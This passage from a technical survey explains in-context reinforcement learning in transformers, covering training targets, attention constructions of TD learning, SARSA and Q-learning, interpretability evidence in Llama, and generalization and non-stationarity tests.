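Lee and colleagues trained one model on five-armed bandits, with each arm's average reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Over 500 pulls on new bandits, it matched both UCB and Thompson sampling. In a second experiment, the arms shared a hidden structure, so pulling one arm also gave information about the others. The training contexts were collected by Thompson sampling, which did not use this structure. The trained model clearly outperformed Thompson sampling and came close to LinUCB, which is given the structure in advance. The model thus improved on the behaviour in its training contexts, but it had been trained to predict the true best arms, which reflected the structure.

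Lee and colleagues trained the model on 80 goals in Dark Room and tested it on the other 20. Given contexts of random steps with an average return of 1.1, the model averaged a return of 61.5 in episodes of 100 steps. When the context included a step onto the goal, the model went straight to the goal. Algorithm distillation did worse with these random contexts. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training target, which is a better policy than the one in the context but not necessarily the best.

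A variant of Dark Room always kept the goal in the same corner but shuffled the effects of the five actions, so the model only had to work out what each action did. Given 100 random steps, it found the best policy for all 20 shuffles held out from training. It could have done this from the changes in position alone. A model that infers its task can therefore improve as its context fills, even if it doesn't use the rewards.

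### What the labels cost

Training a decision-pretrained transformer requires the best action for every query state, whereas algorithm distillation requires learning histories. The best action is easy to identify in a bandit whose arms the experimenters set themselves, and a short rule gives it in Dark Room, but it isn't available as a training label for a task that nobody can solve.

Lee and colleagues also tested a substitute for perfect labels. They trained a separate agent on each of the 80 rooms with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then used the agents' policies as labels and their training records as contexts. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained on perfect labels, and still better than algorithm distillation trained on the same data. This is the cleanest comparison of the two targets, though it comes from one simple game.

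*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* points out that if the only available records show mediocre play, a model trained by ordinary prediction learns to imitate it. The paper's method, the Decision Importance Transformer, estimates how much better each recorded action was than the average for the policy that chose it, then gives the better actions more weight in training.

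### Tasks outside the training prior

The prior in posterior sampling is the distribution of training tasks. A task that never occurred in training has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability stays zero regardless of the data.

Suppose an ideal model has trained only on the two bandits of Wang and colleagues in which one arm wins with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Each win on A multiplies the odds that A is the better arm by 9, and each loss divides them by 9. The model is then tested on a bandit where A wins with probability 0.6 and B with 0.8. If the context holds 50 pulls of A with 30 wins, the odds in favour of A are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one, and the model almost never tries B. With the uniform prior, it would choose B about 40% of the time given the same context.

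The guarantee that Lee and colleagues prove contains the same dependence. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, in tasks with $S$ states and $A$ actions, expected regret is at most of the order

$$C\,H^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AK},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $C$ is the largest ratio between a task's probability at test and its probability in training. If some task is ten times as common at test as in training, the bound is ten times as large. If a test task never occurred in training, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

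Trained networks can do better than this analysis suggests. The model reached the 20 held-out goals in Dark Room even though they had a prior probability of zero. Under the hypothesis that Moeini and colleagues report, an agent would play the nearest training task, stop at a neighbouring cell and earn nothing. The five-armed model also worked with noisier rewards and with rewards of only 0 or 1, which it had not seen in training. These were mild departures from the training tasks, because the average rewards still lay between 0 and 1.

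A wide prior also makes it harder to separate recognising a task from learning it. The uniform prior covers every two-armed bandit with wins and losses, so recognising which one the model faces means learning each arm's probability of winning.

### A learned prior combined with counted evidence

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* (Berkes, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPICE, a method designed to train without optimal action labels and recover from a bad prior. SPICE gives a transformer seven output heads, each of which estimates every action's value, the long-run reward it will bring. The heads train on recorded rewards, so the recorded actions can be poor. On a new task, the mean of the heads' estimates for action $a$ becomes the prior mean $\mu_a$, and the variance of those estimates becomes the prior variance $v_a$.

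A fixed formula then adds the evidence from the context. If the agent has tried action $a$ $n_a$ times with an average result of $\bar y_a$, and a single result has variance $\sigma^2$, the new mean is

$$m_a = \frac{N_a\mu_a + n_a\bar y_a}{N_a + n_a}, \qquad N_a = \frac{\sigma^2}{v_a},$$

and the new variance is $\sigma^2/(N_a+n_a)$. The prior thus counts as $N_a$ imaginary pulls. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of $m_a$ and $\beta$ times the standard deviation, a bonus for ignorance like the one in UCB1. In tasks with many states, each past result counts in proportion to how closely its state resembles the current one, as measured by the transformer's internal representation.

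With $\sigma^2 = 0.09$, a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior variance of 0.03, the prior carries as much weight as three pulls. If six pulls of one arm give an average reward of 0.8, its mean rises to 0.70 and its standard deviation falls to 0.10. An untried arm with the same prior stays at 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The agent picks the arm with the higher total of mean plus $\beta$ standard deviations. With $\beta = 1$ the totals are 0.80 and 0.67, so it stays with the first arm. With $\beta = 3$ they are 1.00 and 1.02, so it switches to the untried arm.

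Berkes and colleagues prove that the method's regret on bandits grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, and that errors in the prior add a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous. The proof assumes that the agent often pulls the best arm, which a confident and wrong prior can prevent. Suppose the prior counts as ten pulls and puts the best arm at 0.2, while the agent has thoroughly explored another arm that averages 0.8. With $\sigma^2 = 0.09$ and the proof's bonus, $\beta = \sqrt{2\ln t}$ at pull $t$, the best arm's estimate plus its bonus does not reach 0.8 until about pull 485 million. The researchers acknowledge that a systematically wrong prior can slow early adaptation.

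The main SPICE experiments used deliberately bad training labels. For bandits, the label was a random arm, and for Dark Room it was the last action of a random walk. SPICE stayed close to UCB over 500 pulls, while the decision-pretrained transformer's final regret was about a hundred times larger. In Dark Room, SPICE soon earned high returns on unseen goals, and the decision-pretrained transformer earned almost nothing. But these labels contained no information about the best action, so no model trained only to predict them could have done well. The algorithm distillation baseline only imitated the same random actions, which made it identical to the decision-pretrained transformer. The experiments therefore don't show how SPICE compares with algorithm distillation trained on real learning histories.

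A fairer test used bandits with 20 arms and drew 80% of the labels from the true best arms. The decision-pretrained transformer was competitive when it had to choose one arm from a fixed context, but its regret over 500 pulls still grew almost linearly. Part of that growth comes from sampling actions at random from its predictions. With this sampling, even an ideal predictor of the labels would pull a wrong arm nearly one time in five after the best arm was obvious.

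SPICE again stayed close to UCB, which needs no training, so the learned prior added little on these bandits. SPICE responds to rewards through a rule the researchers wrote, while the network provides the prior and the measure of similarity between states.

### What each training target does with a reward

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats the decision-pretrained transformer as one case of a general scheme in which a transformer learns to predict an expert's actions from interactions that a different algorithm may have collected. In algorithm distillation, the expert is the learner that produced the history.

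Given the earlier bandit record of three wins in four pulls for A and one in two for B, an ideal model distilled from UCB1 with $c = 1$ would pull B, because UCB1's totals are 1.74 for A and 1.89 for B. An ideal decision-pretrained transformer would pull A with probability 5/7. The distilled model would do the same if its learning histories came from Thompson sampling with the same prior, and the two models' behaviour on such bandits would then not reveal how each was trained.

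A change in the rewards partway through a task could also distinguish the two. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* warns that a model that only predicts the next action may repeat old behaviour after the feedback changes, while a model that estimates uncertain values can give less weight to context that conflicts with current rewards. Inferring a fixed task does not by itself protect against repeating old behaviour. Lee and colleagues shuffled the interactions when they trained on ordinary bandits, so training did not encourage their model to give recent results more weight. If an arm gives a reward of 1 on 40 of its first 50 pulls and 0 on every later pull, its average takes 30 more pulls to fall to 0.5.

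With either target, training determines whether the model favours actions with high rewards or low ones. If Lee and colleagues had labelled each bandit with its worst arm, the same loss would have produced a model that favours low-reward arms. Given the record above, that model would pull B with probability 5/7. Algorithm distillation would also produce a model that favours low rewards if it used histories of an agent that learned to minimise reward.

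## What reinforcement learning fixed weights can compute

Two models trained quite differently can make the same choices on a bandit, so behaviour is often not enough to determine what a frozen network computes. Some researchers therefore study the weights. They have argued that a transformer's weights can be set to carry out a reinforcement learning algorithm, that training can find such a setting, and that a particular language model uses something like such an algorithm, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. In their survey, Moeini and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that a frozen network runs such an algorithm.

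Proving that some set of fixed weights implements a reinforcement learning algorithm is a weak result on its own. A learning algorithm is a function from histories to actions, and, as Wang, Blaser and colleagues point out in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a wide enough network can approximate any function arbitrarily well. An existence proof is more informative when the network is small and its weights are simple enough for training to find.

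### Temporal-difference learning

Most of these proofs concern temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method for estimating the value of a state. The value is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, with a reward $k$ steps later weighted by $\gamma^k$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

An agent could wait until the end of an episode and note what it earned. TD learning instead corrects the estimate after every step, using the reward just received and the estimate for the next state. If a list of numbers $x$ describes the current state, $x'$ the next state, and $r$ is the reward in between, the estimated value is $w \cdot x$ and the update is

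$$w := w + \alpha\,(r + \gamma\, w\cdot x' - w\cdot x)\,x.$$

The expression in brackets is the TD error, which is positive when the step turned out better than expected. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each error moves the estimate. The coefficients $w$ of the value estimate are separate from the network's weights, which stay frozen.

For example, suppose an agent in a corridor with two cells walks from A to B and earns a reward of 1 on leaving B. Each cell has its own coefficient, so $w$ is a list of two value estimates, say 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a step from A to B gives a TD error of 0 + 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, and the estimate for A rises to 0.325. The agent received no reward on this step, but A's estimate rose because B's discounted estimate was higher. Updates like this spread value backwards from the reward, which is how TD learning assigns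 credit to earlier steps.

### One layer as one update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that each layer of a transformer with linear attention can perform one TD update on all the transitions in its context at once. Transformers use attention to combine information from different positions. For each position, attention computes a score for every other position and adds up their contents in proportion to the scores. Standard attention first converts the scores into positive fractions that sum to 1, a step called softmax that linear attention skips.

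The context has one column for each recorded transition, containing $x$, $\gamma x'$ and $r$. A last column contains the state whose value the user wants, followed by zeros. Only the bottom entry of each column changes from layer to layer. In a transition's column, this entry starts as the reward and from then on holds the transition's TD error under the latest estimates. In the last column, it accumulates those errors, each weighted by how much the transition's starting state overlaps with the state in question. After $l$ layers the last column holds $-w_l \cdot x$, and reversing the sign gives the estimated value. The coefficients start at zero and follow the rule

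$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(r_j + \gamma\, w_l\cdot x'_j - w_l\cdot x_j)\,x_j.$$

This is the earlier update averaged over the $n$ transitions. The network never stores $w$ itself.

With $\alpha = 1$ and one walk along the corridor in the context, the calculation goes as follows:

| Layers completed | TD error, A to B | TD error, leaving B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
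|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

With more layers, the estimates would approach the true values of 0.9 and 1. The reward does not affect the estimate for A until the second layer. In a corridor of 20 cells, the reward would take 20 layers to affect the estimate for the first cell. In this construction, a longer context can average out noise but can't reduce the number of layers needed. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also showed that a different restriction on which positions attend to which implements TD(λ), a variant that avoids this limit by passing each error back to several earlier states at once.

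A 15-layer network of this kind estimated values more accurately as its context grew, averaged over 300 random tasks. But it estimates the value of a fixed policy and does not choose actions. The proof also leaves out softmax, which ordinary language models use. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) credits Xie and colleagues with extending the proof to softmax attention in 2026.

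### Whether training finds these weights

Wang, Blaser and colleagues then trained a three-layer network on 4,000 random tasks in which an agent moves along a chain of states. They left every weight free to change and used ordinary TD learning to adjust them, aiming only for accurate value estimates. Averaged over 30 runs, the trained weights closely matched the constructed ones, apart from a scaling factor. The same architecture can also implement the residual gradient method, which corrects the same errors in a different way, but training consistently produced TD learning.

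TD learning appeared only when both the movement probabilities and the descriptions of the states varied across the training tasks, perhaps because the network could otherwise store part of the answer in its weights.

The accompanying theorem is narrower than the experiment. It covers a single layer and averaged updates, and shows that once training reaches a certain family of weight settings, including weights that implement TD learning, it stays there. It does not prove that training reaches that family.

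### Bandit algorithms and the size of the network

*Transformers as Decision Makers* contains the main proofs that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can closely approximate algorithms that choose actions. Two of these algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling, are for bandits in which an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features. The third, UCB-VI, is for tasks with several states and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The networks constructed in the proofs can be very large.

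LinUCB fits a regression to past rewards, and the transformer solves this regression with a fast form of gradient descent spread over its layers. The number of layers grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulls, so a context 100 times as long needs about ten times as many layers. A trained model has a fixed depth, so the proof covers it only up to a certain context length.

For UCB-VI, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the construction uses $2H + 8$ layers and on the order of $HS^2A$ attention heads (parallel attention operations) per layer. Dark Room has 81 cells, five actions and 20 steps per episode, so the construction would need 48 layers and about 656,000 heads per layer, up to a constant factor. The transformer that Laskin and colleagues trained on Dark Room had four layers. It probably used a method that needs much less computation, such as Marks's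 rule of returning to the rewarded cell, although a more compact version of a general algorithm may also exist.

The paper also proves that a transformer trained on enough data imitates the algorithm in its training records. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights comes close to that algorithm and that training finds the setting with the highest likelihood on the data. The proof therefore shows how much data is enough, but not whether gradient descent finds that setting. For the LinUCB guarantee to keep regret near the square root of $T$, the number of pulls, the number of training histories has to grow roughly as $T^{6.5}$, or about 90-fold for each doubling of $T$. This is an upper bound, so real training may need far less data.

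### From estimating values to improving a policy

In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) extended the TD construction to SARSA and actor-critic, two algorithms that improve how an agent acts. SARSA, named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update, applies TD learning to pairs of states and actions. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, so each update changes the policy as well as the estimates. Actor-critic keeps one set of coefficients for the values and another for the policy.

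Liang and Lai proved that a single layer of linear attention with one head can perform either update exactly. For SARSA, the context contains a short run of transitions and a last column with the current coefficients $w$. The weights make the attention score between this column and each transition equal to that transition's TD error. Attention then multiplies each error by the features of the state and action, sums the results and outputs the new $w$.

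The learning system also includes an outside program, which uses the new $w$ to choose the next 20 actions, then gives the network the resulting transitions together with $w$. Old transitions drop out, so everything the system has learned about the task is in the coefficients $w$. By contrast, the frozen transformers of Laskin and colleagues chose the actions themselves, using the raw record.

To train the network, Liang and Lai computed the SARSA update for each context and minimised the squared difference from the network's output:

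$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\| \mathrm{TF}_\theta - w_{\text{SARSA}} \big\|^2.$$

Here $\mathrm{TF}_\theta$ is the output of the transformer with weights $\theta$. This network learned SARSA, which is less surprising than the network of Wang, Blaser and colleagues learning TD, because the training target here is SARSA's own output. The theorem contributes conditions under which training provably reaches the right weights.

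The conditions concern the training data. Features, rewards and coefficients must stay within bounds. The data must vary in every direction, so that any relevant error in the weights shows up in some example, and the effects of errors in the network's two weight matrices must not cancel out. If the weights also start close enough to a correct setting, the loss after training time $t$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(t) \le e^{-2\mu t}\,\mathcal{L}(0),$$

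with a positive constant $\mu$, and the weights converge to a correct setting. There are many correct settings, because multiplying one matrix by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. The theorem treats training as continuous movement down the exact average loss, with some blocks of weights fixed at zero. It does not cover training that starts far from a solution.

In the experiments, weights that started small and random still reached the constructed pattern. Liang and Lai trained on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, then tested the frozen network on 100 new ones. Its returns closely followed those of the SARSA and actor-critic updates and rose towards those of the best policy. On a separate cliff task, the SARSA network found the shortest safe path.

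Liang and Lai say the linear value estimates cause the remaining gap from the best policy, since the real algorithms show the same gap. This seems doubtful for SARSA, which had 36 random features for 36 state-action pairs, almost always enough to represent any set of values exactly. Random exploratory moves or incomplete learning are more likely causes. The main experiments also barely tested long-range credit assignment, because with a discount of 0.5, a reward five steps away counted for only about 3% of its size.

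The results also depended on the architecture and the input. A network with two ReLU attention heads, which replace negative scores with zero, matched the real algorithm, but networks with one ReLU or softmax head did not. The actor-critic network relied on an advance calculation of how each action's probability depends on the policy's coefficients. When Liang and Lai supplied the raw features instead, the network no longer reproduced the exact policy update.

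### Learning from another agent's poor choices

SARSA estimates the value of an action partly from the next action in the record, so a poor next action lowers the estimate. Q-learning instead uses the next action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the next state offers actions with estimated values of 0.8 and 0.2, and the recorded agent took the worse one. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, SARSA moves the earlier estimate towards 0.18, and Q-learning moves it towards 0.72. A model that ran Q-learning in context could learn a good policy from bad play instead of imitating it, provided that the record covered enough states and actions.

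Mo and colleagues proved that two attention layers can carry out a softened form of Q-learning. The first layer uses softmax to average the values of the possible next actions, weighting an action of value $q$ in proportion to $e^{q/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The second uses linear attention to make the update. Lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the target in the example from about 0.60 to about 0.72, which is almost the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

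Sharper choices take longer to learn. In the worst case that Mo and colleagues analyse, the number of training steps grows as $\tau^{-5}$, so lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies it by about 3,000. As with SARSA, they trained the network to reproduce the algorithm's own updates, and their convergence proof is local. The context also lists the features of every possible next action, and a fixed mask marks which of them belong to which transition. A language model given a plain record of its attempts would have to work this out.

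### TD errors inside a language model

A language model trained on ordinary text has had no such help. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors inside Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. In their main task, the model chose left or right twice per episode, and only the second choice could bring a reward. The prompt told it to maximise reward and listed its earlier choices and their results. The researchers made the choices at random in the first seven of 30 episodes, so the model didn't have to do all the exploring itself.

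Over 100 runs, Llama earned significantly more than chance and often found the best policy, while the 8B version stayed near chance. A Q-learning model predicted Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards (a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 against 2,864, where lower is better). A model based only on repetition predicted them worse than chance, which is evidence against simple imitation of the context on this task.

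Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's internal activity. These networks re-express the activity as a combination of features, few of which are active at any moment. They compared the features with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model. The best match, in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Because this feature was picked from a large number, the correlation alone is modest evidence.

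The intervention is stronger evidence. When the researchers set this one feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned significantly less and behaved less like a Q-learner. When they instead switched off the feature in that block that correlated least with TD errors, Llama's behaviour did not become less like Q-learning. Both tests replaced the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so errors in the reconstruction are unlikely to explain the difference.

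In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. Switching off four features whose correlation with TD errors was at least 0.75 made its predictions worse, while switching off control features had little effect.

Similar features appeared in a task with no rewards, in which Llama predicted a random walk among 15 connected points. TD learning can be applied to this task by estimating future points instead of future rewards. The best feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the TD error of that calculation. Switching it off lowered the accuracy of Llama's next-point predictions from 24.3% to 18.9%. Random guessing would give about 6.7%, so most of the ability survived. The signs of TD errors also recovered quickly in later blocks. A TD-like feature alone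 does not show that a model is pursuing reward, since the model may use the same kind of signal for plain prediction.

Demircan and colleagues did not trace how Llama computes these signals or uses them to update its estimates. They studied one model, trained separate autoencoders for each task and used short records, at most 401 observations in the random walk. Their results also don't confirm that Llama works like the constructed networks. In the construction of Wang, Blaser and colleagues, every layer recalculates the error for each past transition, and over enough layers the errors in a predictable task shrink towards zero. The feature in Llama's 34th block instead rose and fell in response to unexpected events, like the error of an agent that learns one step at a time.

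## How far trained in-context learning carries to unfamiliar tasks

The usefulness of a frozen network's learning procedure depends on how far it generalizes beyond the training tasks. Papers often call every test task "unseen", even though some are much further from the training tasks than others.

The smallest change from the training tasks is a new goal in the same room, as in Lee and colleagues' Dark Room test. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* repeats that test and adds a control task with 35 target velocities for training and five for testing. It is somewhat harder to handle a new combination of known parts, such as a key and a door in cells that the model has met separately but never together. With new dynamics, the same actions have different effects, for example because gravity is stronger. A new kind of environment has different rules and different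 observations, as when a model trained on card games has to find its way through a maze.

### DeepMind's adaptive agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) made the largest early attempt, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team trained its agent as in RL², but used a transformer with up to 265 million parameters. The tasks take place in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that the agent sees in first person.

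Each task combines a layout, a goal and a set of production rules. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. A task can hide some or all of its rules, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory.

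The training pool held 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 layouts and 500,000 sets of goals and rules. Most random tasks were probably too easy or too hard to learn from, so an automatic curriculum kept selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

The team tested the frozen agent on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. On more than 80% of them, it scored higher when it had more episodes. It kept improving with up to 13 episodes, although it never had more than six in training. On 30 tasks that the team designed by hand, its median score rose about as steeply as that of human players, though lag in the game may have lowered the human scores.

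These results show transfer to new combinations of known parts on a very large scale. The hidden rules change the dynamics, but they are built from objects and relations that the agent met in training. The agent's failure on a task called Spacer Tool fits this reading. The task requires using one object to move another, which people could do, but such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Models trained on 25 billion tasks also did better on held-out tasks than models of the same size trained on 200 million.

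The agent receives a description of its goal at every step, so it does not need rewards to identify it. It still has to discover the hidden rules, but it can see their effects when objects vanish and appear. Its improvement therefore need not depend on the rewards in its memory, although they are part of its input.

### One model across many domains

Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, applied algorithm distillation to 87 tasks from four domains: simulated jointed bodies, a robot arm, a pair of robot hands and an industrial control problem. They made the training histories much as Zisman and colleagues had, by mixing noise into an expert's actions and gradually removing it. The 300-million-parameter model receives a label for the group of tasks that share the same observations and actions, but not for the individual task.

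On its training tasks, the frozen model started with an empty context and improved over many episodes until it performed nearly as well as the experts. Polubarov and colleagues then made gravity 10% stronger or weaker, added viscosity that was absent in training, and raised the industrial setpoint, a parameter of the control problem, from the training range of 0 to 75 to between 80 and 100. The model still came close to expert level, though it needed more episodes under the changed physics and ended slightly lower with the new setpoints.

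New tasks for the same robots were much harder. On a scale where 0% matches random actions and 100% matches the expert, the model scored 47% at unlocking a door with the robot arm but performed at random level at picking an object from a bin. With the two hands, it scored 31% at opening a door inward and did worse than random with a kettle. Its score at opening the door stayed steady from episode to episode, which suggests that the skill came more from training than from learning from the rewards. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the model is "not yet capable to handle significantly new tasks".

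In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched the successor model to the training target of the decision-pretrained transformer. They trained the 928-million-parameter model on 209 tasks in ten domains, which now include driving and the heating and cooling of buildings. They held out 46 tasks from the same domains.

Polubarov and colleagues first gave the model 2,500 steps of expert play on each held-out task. It reached 102% of expert level in driving, 100% and 92% in two other control domains, and 78% in managing energy use. The model could succeed here by copying the expert, and the researchers describe the result as in-context imitation. They also found that the model's choices became less varied as the context grew from nothing to 500 expert steps. They take this as evidence of posterior sampling, but a model that imitates the expert would also become more certain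 as it saw more expert play.

In eight of the ten domains, the model did about as well starting with an empty context as it did with demonstrations. This may not be learning from reward either, because on the training tasks in four domains, including driving, the model was close to expert level in its first episode. If the held-out tasks are similar enough to the training tasks, the model will perform well on them before its context contains anything to learn from.

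On held-out tasks, demonstrations raised the model's score from 0.14 to 0.69 for the robot arm and from −0.43 to 0.07 for the two hands, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert. With the arm, the model could evidently use good evidence about a new task but could not collect it. Polubarov and colleagues name weak exploration as a limitation, and they cite the view that these arm tasks are unrealistic without additional information. On arm tasks from training with the goal moved to a new position, the model scored 0.85 without demonstrations. The difference between this score and the 0.14 on held-out tasks is the clearest measurement here of how much harder a new task was for the model than a new goal.

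Neither model can work in an entirely new kind of environment, because both use separate input and output networks for each group of tasks. A robot with a different number of joints, for example, would have no matching network. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes two other approaches. OmniRL is trained on a vast number of randomly generated tasks, but all of them have discrete states and actions. ICR-RL itself turns reinforcement learning into regression, which it performs with a ready-made model that was never trained on rewards. It does no reinforcement learning in advance, so the procedure its designers wrote is largely what carries over to a new environment.

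### Language models fine-tuned to learn in context

Language models avoid the problem of fixed formats because they can read any game described in words. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid with holes in the ice. The model cannot see the map, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move.

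The training data came from ordinary reinforcement learning agents on 250 maps. Rentschler and Roberts shuffled the episodes, so the data contained no record of improvement for the model to imitate. They used DQN to train the model to estimate the long-run value of each move from everything in the context, and it plays the move with the highest estimate.

On 50 new maps the same size as those in training, the model reached the goal in about 10% of the early episodes and roughly ten times as often later. But the researchers forced it to explore by making all its moves random in the first episode, then reducing the share of random moves to zero over 20 episodes. The early 10% therefore mostly measures random play, and part of the rise came from phasing out the random moves. The rest probably depended on the context, since a player who knows nothing about a map cannot reliably avoid its holes.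 The model also improved on maps larger than any in training, but by less.

Without forced exploration, the model did poorly. It usually avoided the holes but walked the same loop until its moves ran out. Its training had rewarded only success within the current episode, so it did not reward exploration that would help only in later ones.

Another experiment tested whether the model could combine partial experience. The context showed two paths that crossed, one ending in a hole and the other at the goal. To win, the model had to start on the first path and switch to the second at the crossing, which it did in all five trials. Copying either path from start to finish would not have worked, but a model that estimates values can solve the puzzle. If the goal is three moves from the crossing, the discount of 0.9 used in training makes the right move there worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the move that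 leads to the crossing worth $0.9^3 = 0.73$. The moves towards the hole are worth nothing. Five trials on one puzzle are weak evidence that the model can combine experience this way in general.

The quality of the training data made little difference to the final scores. Rentschler and Roberts trained one model on data sampled so that a failed episode was five times as likely to be picked as a successful one, and another with the odds reversed. The model trained on mostly successful episodes scored slightly worse. A model that learns the value of each move, rather than imitating the recorded moves, can learn from a fall into a hole which move to avoid.

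Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested language models on new kinds of environment. They trained Qwen3 models on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors, with three episodes of each task. The reward counted successes across all three episodes, which encourages early exploration, as in RL². Rentschler and Roberts had proposed such a reward to remedy weak exploration.

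The test games were a maze with an unknown map, and Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden sequence and learns how close each guess was. The frozen 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2's average success rate on these games. It did much better than models fine-tuned with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the gains grew with model size. Lin and colleagues report that an earlier method, PAPRIKA, had succeeded on only 2% of its Mastermind games.

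This is the best evidence of transfer to a new kind of environment, but the games were new only in the sense that the fine-tuning didn't include them. Qwen3's earlier training data almost certainly covered mazes and Mastermind, and Wordle closely resembles Mastermind. Both test games also give informative feedback apart from the reward. A player who sees a wall or learns that two symbols are right can reason from that, and would improve even without the record of successes.

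As of late 2026, researchers have shown that trained in-context learning can transfer to new goals, new combinations of known parts and moderate changes in dynamics. On new tasks in a familiar domain, performance ranges from near-expert play to worse than random. None of these experiments shows a frozen model learning a completely unfamiliar kind of task from reward alone.

### Evidence that drops out of the context

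Even on a familiar task, a model can learn only from what is still in its context. The first Vintix model's context holds the last 8,192 steps, and its successor's holds 4,096. Those 4,096 steps cover about 40 episodes with the robot arm, but fewer than six average episodes of one of the building-control tasks. *ReLIC* (2024) extended in-context reinforcement learning to 64,000 steps in visual tasks. Language models need far more context for each step. Lin and colleagues' models had room for 32,768 tokens, so the runs stopped at three episodes, or at most 30 moves.

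DeepMind's agent did better with a longer memory even when a shorter one seemed sufficient. Five episodes take at most 1,500 steps, yet scores over five episodes kept rising as the team extended the memory from 1,800 steps to 4,200. With the 1,800-step memory, the agent could directly access only the last 300 steps, and earlier information reached it indirectly, through several layers of the network. The Adaptive Agents Team suggests that stored activity is easier for the network to use than information passed through layers.

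A two-armed bandit illustrates what goes wrong when the record is incomplete. Suppose arm A wins with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2, and an ideal decision-pretrained transformer, trained on bandits with uniformly distributed win probabilities, chooses between them. After 90 pulls of A with 72 wins and 10 pulls of B with 2 wins, the transformer almost never pulls B.

Now suppose the context holds only the last 20 pulls, all of them on A, with 16 wins. The model has no evidence left about B, so it pulls B with probability 5/22, or 23%. A few losses make it avoid B again, but as it keeps pulling A, new evidence that A is good pushes those losses out of the context, and the model returns to trying B.

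### When the rewards or dynamics change

Keeping the whole record would solve this problem only if the arms' probabilities stay the same. Suppose they swap after the first 100 pulls. The full record still favors A, and if the model pulls A another 90 times and wins 18, A's record is 90 wins in 180 pulls. B's is still 2 in 10, so the model pulls B less than 4% of the time. With a context of 20 pulls, it would have recovered much sooner. If it pulled A 20 times after the swap and won 4, it would then pull B with probability 17/22, or 77%.

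The usual measure of regret can hide this failure because it compares the model with the best fixed arm. Over the 190 pulls, the model with the full record wins 92 times on average. Always pulling A, the best fixed arm, would win 98 times, so the model's regret is only 6. A player who changed arms at the right moment would win 152 times. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* therefore recommends dynamic regret, which compares the model with the best policy at each moment and is 60 here. The paper also recommends measuring how long a model takes to recover after a change.

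The survey calls an item in the context valid if the model decides better with it than without it in the current environment. A's 72 early wins are valid before the swap, harmful after it, and useful again if the arms swap back, so age alone does not determine validity. Keeping only recent evidence handles a single lasting change, and keeping everything suits a fixed task or one whose old conditions return, but neither rule detects which situation applies.

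In longer tasks, the old evidence can be more misleading. If the goal moves, the successful episodes in the record lead to its old location, and a model that has learned to imitate high-return episodes may go there. If the controls change, "left" in the record no longer refers to the same movement.

Tests on held-out tasks do not reveal these failures, because they usually begin with an empty context and keep the task fixed. Moeini and colleagues define in-context improvement as performance that rises as the context gets longer, provided the context always concerns the current task. After an unannounced change, the context still contains material from the old task, so this condition no longer holds, and the model has to detect the change from its results.

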